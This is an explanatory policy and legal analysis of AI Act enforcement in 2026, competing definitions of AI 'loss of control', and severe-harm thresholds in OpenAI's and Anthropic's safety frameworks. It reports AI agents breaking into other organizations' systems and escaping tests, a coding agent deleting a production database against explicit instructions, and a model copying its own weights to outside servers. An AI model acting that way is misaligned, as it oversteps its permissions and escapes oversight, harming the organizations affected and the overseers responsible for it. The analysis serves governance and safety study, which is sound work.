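Carey's infrastructure example concerns where someone uses a model. The act covers that separately, through its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of electricity and water supplies. Those rules would answer much of the objection, but they don't apply yet.

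### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It did not change the definitions of systemic risk, high-impact capabilities and serious incident, or the articles on model classification and providers' duties.

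The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. According to the amendment's preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company is complying.

It also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This partly answers another of Carey's criticisms, that the act puts heavy duties on models but few on the products through which they cause harm. One office can now examine both, although the duties remain different.

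Detailed rules followed on July 20 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials who evaluate a model can demand its weights, source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

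The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as September 1 and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

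The Commission became more direct after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating both companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Euronews described the incidents as the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

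The office is preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). It has not yet fined either company, which is not unusual at this stage. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines in their first year.

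Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development "before they are placed on the market". The model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI could argue that it falls outside the rules. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already available in the EU, but the Commission has declined to say which versions were. OpenAI could also point out that the attack took place in July, before the power to impose fines took effect.

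The Commission's best answer is that the duties already applied in July. If OpenAI had other models on the EU market, it had to assess and mitigate their systemic risks, and the agents' escape from its tests may be evidence that its methods were inadequate. The Commission then wouldn't have to show that the duties covered the research model, but it would have to connect the failure to a model they did cover.

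## "Loss of control" in official and expert reports

None of the three state laws defines control, which leaves unclear when a model has evaded it. Scientific and official reports do define loss of control, but their definitions differ on how serious the failure must be. The broadest would include an agent that ignores an instruction for five minutes, while the narrowest include only disasters on the scale of human extinction.

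### The International AI Safety Report

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to "adjust or halt its behaviour if it is acting in unwanted ways". It defined a loss of control scenario as one in which at least one general-purpose AI system comes to operate outside "anyone's control", with "no clear path to regaining control".

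In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced the final phrase of the definition. It still requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control, but regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible".

If copies of a model were running in data centers across Europe and evading every search, the only sure remedy might be to cut the power to all of those data centers for a month. The 2025 definition arguably wouldn't cover this case, because there is a clear path to regaining control, however ruinous, but the 2026 definition would. Stix and colleagues had pointed out this uncertainty about the 2025 definition in *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025, and Charlotte Stix was also in the writing group for the 2026 edition.

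The change may also exclude some cases. If a model has spread to a few hundred old office computers and nobody knows how to stop it, there is no clear path to regaining control, but the eventual remedy may be a cheap software patch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", so both versions remain in use.

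Neither edition's definition mentions harm. The 2025 report notes that the consequences need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, nonetheless adopts the 2026 definition because he thinks it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The scenarios Bengio and colleagues discuss, which they describe as particularly severe, do fit that limit, but the definition's wording does not impose it. A model that only copied itself slowly and that nobody could delete would meet the definition while harming almost no one.

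### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It may do this because someone instructed it to, but researchers more often worry about misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users or society.

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control. They hand important decisions to AI systems whose reasoning is too fast, complex or opaque to check, or they trust the systems so much that they no longer try. The 2025 report connects this to research on automation bias, which has found many cases of people relying complacently on automated recommendations. Competition can have the same effect. For example, a bank will struggle to keep a human reviewer who takes an hour to approve a loan if its rivals let AI do it in a second.

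Bengio and colleagues' 2026 chapter on loss of control defines the term to cover both active and passive kinds, but in a footnote they restrict the chapter to the active kind, in which systems undermine control. They partly discuss similar passive scenarios under risks to human autonomy. People who quote the definition can easily miss that the chapter's evidence concerns only the active kind.

### Likelihood and disagreement

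According to the 2026 edition, active loss of control requires three conditions. AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. And people must deploy them where the systems have, or can gain, the access to do damage. For example, an agent that works inside a cloud computing company has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

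Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI. Others consider such outcomes implausible because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

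Some of the disagreement may also arise because the term is broad. The 2026 definition covers both extinction and a rogue agent that would cost $50 billion to remove. A skeptic who dismisses the first might accept that the second could happen, so two people can disagree about whether "loss of control" is likely while having different events in mind.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. More evidence came in July. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten test runs of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, Schwab and colleagues report. But OpenAI could still shut down its agents once it understood what they were doing, so even the attack on Hugging Face does not meet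 the 2026 definition of loss of control.

### European, British and Chinese documents

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets a much lower threshold. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. The Code lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources of the risk, but it doesn't require any of them, and it doesn't require the loss to be hard to reverse.

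Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named loss of control as a risk from frontier AI, alongside misuse and societal harms. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, but the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government, so its definition of loss of control is not an official British one.

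China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to promote coordinated efforts on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. A second version, released in September 2025, adds technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about loss of control in a new Chinese standards roadmap, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

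### The search for a common definition

Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control in the AI literature. The research organization RAND, for example, refers to failures of oversight that lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", while a US Senate bill includes cases where an AI system merely deviates from its operators' rules. Some researchers think only a system more intelligent than humans could escape control, but others set no such condition.

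Stix and colleagues also looked at other safety-critical industries, but concluded that their meanings of "loss of control" transfer poorly to AI, partly because none of these industries has had to deal with a system that might itself drive the loss of control. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing container of radioactive material. In cybersecurity, it can mean unauthorized access to personal data.

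They therefore reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They placed these 12 on a graph of severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the results to propose three grades:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain. Stix and colleagues do not count this as loss of control.
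- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

Stix and colleagues set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so it could also have justified a much lower threshold.

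The 12 scenarios don't show where the line should be either, because even the least severe would cause about $30 billion of damage. All 12 would fall above a boundary of either $200 million or $20 billion. Researchers, unsurprisingly, rarely write detailed scenarios about small failures. That shows which failures worry them most, but it is weak evidence that small ones aren't losses of control.

A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage to score both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but impossible to stop. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted.

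The Institute for Security and Technology also uses graded warning levels, from 0 to 5. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), it defines loss of control as an AI system departing from its authorized limits so far that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to "a previous safe state". An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called loss of control "poorly defined to date".

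### Control in engineering

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that engineers use to study accidents. The method treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, or "safety constraints". A controller, which may be a person or a machine, receives information from sensors and acts to keep the system within those limits, and control has failed if the system leaves them.

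Suppose an AI model runs a chemical reactor that must stay below 200 degrees. A faulty sensor reads 20 degrees too low, so when the model heats the reactor until the sensor reads 190 degrees, the real temperature is 210. The model is doing what its operators want, and they could switch it off at any moment, but they have lost control of the reactor in the engineering sense. The International AI Safety Report's definitions would apply only if regaining control was very hard.

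This approach focuses on where control can fail, such as in the sensors, the controller's understanding of the situation, or delays between a decision and its effect. It also shows how control can fail gradually. If a hospital's staff check fewer of an AI system's decisions each month, they may lose control without any single day standing out as the day it happened. A system can also become dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended.

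But the approach depends on someone having set the right limits. If nobody thought to forbid a group of agents from sharing passwords, they can do so without breaching a constraint. Barrett and colleagues also analyze only a simple arrangement in ordinary operation. They exclude systems that have many AI agents, modify themselves or have no single controller, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

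### Permanence, harm and resistance

The definitions differ on whether control must be lost permanently and whether serious harm must occur, but none requires the AI system to resist.

| Definition | Must control be gone for good? | Must there be serious harm? | Must the system resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No, but there must be no clear path to regaining it | No | No |
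| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No, but regaining it must be at least extremely costly | No | No, though the chapter concerns systems that do |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Not in the definition, but a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market | No |
| RAND | No | The consequences must be at least potentially catastrophic | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No, but the operator must be unable to prevent bad outcomes or restore a safe state | No | No |
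| Stix and colleagues, bounded | No, but containment must be difficult | Yes, above about $1.4 billion | No |
| Stix and colleagues, strict | Yes | Yes, such as human extinction | No |
| Barrett and colleagues | No | No, a breach of a safety limit is enough | No |

The last column is surprising because most research on loss of control concerns systems that resist control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that a merely unpredictable system could escape control, but it examines only the evidence on systems that seek power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if an AI system's errors cut the connections between a power grid and its operators, nobody may be in control of the grid. The state laws are narrower than this, since a model that "evades" control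 presumably has to do something to get around it.

The threshold for what counts as loss of control should depend on the definition's purpose. Emergency planners need a high threshold, because people would soon stop paying attention to a national plan that was activated whenever an agent ignored an instruction. A developer assessing a model before release needs a lower threshold, because small failures may be the only warning the developer gets.

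### An agent that deletes a database

Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. Suppose the user notices and stops the agent within minutes.

This is not loss of control under either edition of the International AI Safety Report, because the user easily regained control of the agent, even if the data is permanently lost. In the engineering sense, the user did lose control, because the agent broke a clear limit. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, the answer may depend on whether the company kept a backup from which it could restore a safe state.

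The EU's definition, read literally, also applies, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues reject this reading because the Code defines loss of control as a kind of systemic risk, and one lost database would hardly have a significant effect on the EU market. Their argument is convincing for a single accident. But if the same model were likely to ignore instructions at thousands of companies, the developer should treat the deletion as evidence of a systemic risk.

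The grades work less well if the database is extremely valuable. If it held a country's only land registry and cost $2 billion to rebuild, the event would be above the damage threshold for bounded loss of control, which is supposed to be difficult to contain, even though someone stopped the agent within minutes. It is more sensible to call this a very expensive deviation, because the problem was the lack of a backup rather than difficulty stopping the agent.

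### A model that copies itself to outside servers

Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. In February 2026, they wrote that models still could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

If a model copies its own weights and the copy only sits in storage, neither edition's definition applies, because the copy isn't operating. If the copy is running on one rented server and the hosting company will delete it after a phone call, regaining control is easy. If it has spread to thousands of hacked machines and evades searches, it probably meets both definitions, even if it has hurt nobody.

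The word "anyone's" also narrows the definition. If a criminal gang runs the copy and the copy obeys, the developer has lost control of it, but the gang controls it. The gang may be just as dangerous as a rogue model, but the International AI Safety Report would classify the danger as malicious use rather than loss of control.

The EU's definition applies much sooner, because the developer can no longer reliably shut down the running copy. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) counts a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as "self-exfiltration", even if the model never transfers them. The Code also lists self-exfiltration among insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees.

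The grades that Stix and colleagues propose don't cover thousands of harmless AI copies that nobody can remove. Such copies are too hard to contain to count as a deviation but cause too little damage to count as a bounded loss of control. They are still worth taking seriously. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could become active again once the authorities relax their emergency measures, so he wants responders to eliminate the threat before restoring normal service.

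### An economy that cannot afford to switch its AI off

In a hypothetical country, AI systems schedule the electricity, process the payments and plan the food deliveries. Every system has a working off switch, but few people remember how to do the work themselves, and turning the systems off for a week would kill thousands.

People can depend on a system and still control it. No modern country could switch off its electricity grid for a month without serious harm, but engineers control the grid because they can adjust it while it runs. The 2025 report's definition of control includes this ability to adjust a system. People are still in control of AI systems as long as they can notice and correct the systems' bad decisions.

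The situation changes if the systems start to neglect some towns and nobody understands them well enough to fix the problem. People can then only switch the systems off, and the consequences would be unacceptable. This fits the 2026 definition, because regaining control would be extremely costly. It fits the 2025 wording less clearly, because switching the systems off is an obvious, though terrible, way to regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* expressly includes scenarios in which people passively cede control.

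The EU's definition is awkward here because it concerns the ability to shut down "a model". A country might depend on 40 models from ten companies and be able to replace any one of them easily. Each company could honestly conclude that people can still shut down its own models, even though the country couldn't manage without all 40 at once.

Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method, and Barrett and colleagues do not analyze systems without a single controller. Whether human dependence on AI could become permanent is a question about existential risk.

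Gruetzemacher classes the case of a country that depends too heavily on its AI systems to switch them off as accidental loss of control. He distinguishes this from the adversarial kind, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. For accidental cases he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. These would suit a group of trading agents that spirals out of control in seconds, but they suit this country badly because it could not withstand an automatic shutdown. His proposals for resilience are more useful here. With backup supplies of food, medicine and power, the country could survive a week without its AI systems, and the off switches would give people real control again.

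## "Severe harm" in AI developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI's main safety framework addresses disasters with thousands of victims, and Anthropic's addresses threats to human survival or to the stability of the world. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as starting at 51 casualties. Both companies now use two scales of harm, because the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers these smaller disasters too.

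The research organization METR proposed safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. OpenAI's definition of the harm it wants to prevent includes figures, while Anthropic's does not.

### OpenAI's figures

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026. OpenAI announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face intrusion, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not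 how much harm counts as severe.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. A nerve-agent attack that killed 500 people would be among the deadliest terrorist attacks in history, but it would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The $6.3 billion Binance theft is about 3 percent of OpenAI's dollar threshold. OpenAI's test is easier to meet in one respect, because "economic damage" naturally includes lost sales, which probably don't count as property losses under the state laws.

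OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

Size alone does not bring a danger under the framework's closest watch. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if it meets five criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm.
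- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the relevant abilities.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale above.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly prevent it from following.

The last criterion excludes most gradual harm, such as slowly rising unemployment, because governments would have years to respond.

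The second criterion is harder to defend, because a danger can be just as serious when there is no good test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, "research categories", for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. The list includes a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its own safeguards, and to help with nuclear or radiological weapons. The three areas OpenAI fully tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

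### Anthropic's "plain meaning"

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to a footnote, this is the term's "plain meaning", and Anthropic deals with statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate documents.

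This is an odd use of "plain meaning", because most people would call an explosion that killed 300 people a catastrophe, though it would hardly destabilize global systems. The definition works better as a statement of priorities than as a test, because it can't settle borderline cases. The policy is more concrete about novel chemical and biological weapons, where it uses the benchmark of an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

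Anthropic has also changed how its policy responds to catastrophic risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

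The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under the new version, identifying a catastrophic risk no longer leads automatically to a pause.

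OpenAI's safeguards can also depend on what its rivals release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

### How a capability threshold stands in for a catastrophe

A company has to assess a model's potential for severe harm before releasing it. To do this, it imagines a disaster, such as one that kills thousands of people, identifies the model capabilities that would make that disaster much more likely, and tests for them. In practice, staff use the capability threshold as their definition of catastrophe.

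OpenAI sets two levels in each area it tracks. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing dangers and needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned that a single attacker could cause a disaster by hacking military or industrial systems.

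OpenAI's model Astra was the first to cross this threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it concluded that the model met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

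The evidence came from several kinds of test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

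None of these tests estimates casualties. OpenAI has to judge how strongly a model's ability to break into a browser suggests that it could help shut down a power grid, and whether a few impressive examples count as "many" critical systems. It seems to have been cautious. But given the same results, another company could require an attack on real industrial equipment and place the model a level lower without changing its definition of severe harm.

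Crossing the threshold did not stop the release. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls. By September 1, it judged the safeguards sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. "Critical" therefore means that a model needs the strongest safeguards, and OpenAI can still release it once it judges them sufficient.

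OpenAI prepared for two dangers from Astra: criminals using it to attack protected systems, and the model attacking them without authorization. SB 53's unsupervised-conduct clause covers the second danger, but probably not attacks that criminals closely direct. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is therefore less restrictive about how a disaster comes about, though it requires a much larger disaster than the law does.

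### Automated AI research

Both companies also have thresholds for AI that does AI research, a pathway the state laws do not list. These thresholds are less directly tied to any particular disaster. They address the worry that dangerous abilities could appear faster than people can test for them or keep control of the models.

OpenAI places a model at the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". A model also qualifies if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The framework gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor, o3, as an example of one generation.

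Anthropic also has two tests. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (no more than about five times what those people cost). The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further.

Doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, making training nine times as effective. To meet the threshold, training would have to become 81 (9 × 9) times as effective in one year. Anthropic (2026) explains in the April 2026 entry of its change log that the earlier wording could have been misread as doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

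*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold, progress at five times the normal speed for "several months", comes too late because about three years of progress could accumulate before anyone declared it met. That estimate is right if "several months" means about seven, which would yield 35 months of progress, but three months would yield only 15. Because the estimate depends on the length of this period, the essay's complaint that OpenAI never defines "several months" is at least as important.

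The essay also objects that no outside evaluator checked this category for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although outsiders examined the other tracked categories. It proposes that an independent body trigger a halt once models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months. OpenAI could reply that the "superhuman" test might give an earlier warning than the fivefold one, though the "superhuman" test is also vague, because a model may write code far better than any person and still choose experiments poorly.

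### Manipulation: dropped and partly restored

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a risk category and defined its Critical level as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" because the framework covers only a specific definition of severe harms, as Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

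Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service, and watch for violations after release. This may suit ordinary propaganda, which depends heavily on who is using the model and how. But Zvi found the explanation unconvincing. A model that could persuade almost anyone of anything could surely cause severe harm, for example by talking a power company's staff into switching off their safety systems.

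OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brought the category back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" because the EU's code of practice requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for it, though it sets three each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It still thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand.

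Similarly, the governance framework includes nuclear and radiological weapons because the state laws name them, but its CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical abilities. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. Those are good reasons to consider a nuclear attack less likely, but the company still has no public threshold for a danger that the statute expressly lists.

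### One company, two definitions

Both companies responded to SB 53 by writing a second document instead of changing their main framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on December 19 that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. In its announcement, Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control.

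OpenAI published its governance framework the following May. The company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

| Document | Harm it aims to prevent | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
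| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Threats such as human extinction or the destabilization of global systems; no overall figure | Include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
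| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Catastrophic risks under SB 53 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, AI sabotage, loss of control |

OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both of its documents, where it means thousands of victims in one and includes just over 50 in the other. Having two definitions can make sense, since a company may want its most senior people to concentrate on the very worst outcomes while other staff handle a legal duty that starts much lower. But because OpenAI uses the same phrase for both, someone who reads that it has "sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm" needs to know which document the company means.

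OpenAI's governance framework also slightly misstates SB 53's threshold. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the law counts both deaths and serious injuries. The mistake may have no legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of what its definition includes. But an employee who used the document as a checklist could overlook a chemical attack that blinded 200 people and killed 10.

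More importantly, the thresholds may no longer be in the right place. OpenAI took the upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework, where they are meant to catch risks to thousands of people. A model that can teach a novice to make a known nerve agent reaches the second tier, and it could clearly cause 51 casualties. But suppose a model only helps a trained chemist fix a failed synthesis, and the chemist then kills 60 people. That model might stay in the lowest tier, which includes models that lower barriers for experts, even though its help could be "expert-level assistance" under SB 53.

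OpenAI could answer that the tiers are only part of its assessment, since it also considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards. That reply is fair if its staff keep looking for disasters of this size even after a model falls into the lowest tier.

### Anthropic's proposal for governments

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals published in June mainly for the US federal government, recommends a definition of catastrophic risk "in line with" the one in California's SB 53. Its own text is looser, however. It keeps the words "foreseeable and material" and "materially contribute", but replaces SB 53's figures with "significant death, injury, or damage" and leaves out the single-incident rule and the exclusions.

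Instead of California's pathways, the proposal lists four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Anthropic chose them because it thinks they could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term. The list omits chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, although Anthropic's own policy covers chemical weapons and SB 53 covers all three. But the offensive cyber category does not require a model to act unsupervised, so it could include the closely directed attacks that California's definition leaves out.

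The categories would matter more than California's do, because Anthropic wants independent evaluators to examine them and discusses ways for a government agency to block unsafe models. Under one option, the agency could block a model if an assessment found that, even with safeguards, it posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories. The agency might not be able to use this power against a model that was dangerous only because it helped people make nerve gas, unless lawmakers added chemical weapons to the list.

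Anthropic's proposal also defines reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53. It would require a report of any theft of a covered model's weights, even if no one was hurt. Loss of control would still be reportable only if it caused death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion would not have qualified on that ground.

Anthropic wants governments to use roughly California's meaning of "catastrophic risk", but it reserves the term in its own policy for something close to the end of civilization. These positions are compatible, since a company can reasonably support a law that covers more than its internal policy does. But using two meanings makes the phrase unreliable in public debate. If Anthropic reported that catastrophic risk from a model was "very low", the statement could be true in the company's sense even if there were a real chance of an attack with 100 victims.

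### What a company's definition binds it to

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the framework it publishes. The statute defines catastrophic risk, so the developer cannot narrow the harm its framework must address. A framework limited to disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths would not be enough. But the developer chooses the capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, which determine when it must act.

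Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that can design a new pandemic virus. If it continues training such a model, it breaks the law, even if it never releases the model. If it had promised only to "review the situation" at that point, it could conduct a review, continue training and still comply. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

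OpenAI's obligations under California law could depend on which of its two documents applies. The rule about halting development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI identifies a different document, its governance framework, as its framework under California law. That document has the same cybersecurity threshold in its top tier but no rule about halting development. In it, OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. California could argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices. OpenAI would have the stronger argument, because it states clearly which document it wrote for the law.

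The main frameworks still have some legal weight. The ban on misleading statements in California's SB 53 also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that advertised a voluntary rule about halting development and secretly ignored it could violate the ban, even if the rule appeared in no compliance document.

A company can also change its promises. It must publish any material change to its legally required framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but the state doesn't have to approve the change or accept the justification. Such documents can change quickly. Anthropic's voluntary policy went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

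When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that developers would be publicly accountable for their frameworks' commitments or face monetary penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and her coauthors are more optimistic about trusting companies to design their own practices while governments verify them, but they also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Illinois's yearly audits should help from 2028 by checking whether companies kept their promises, but a company that set its thresholds too high could pass the audit and still miss the risk.

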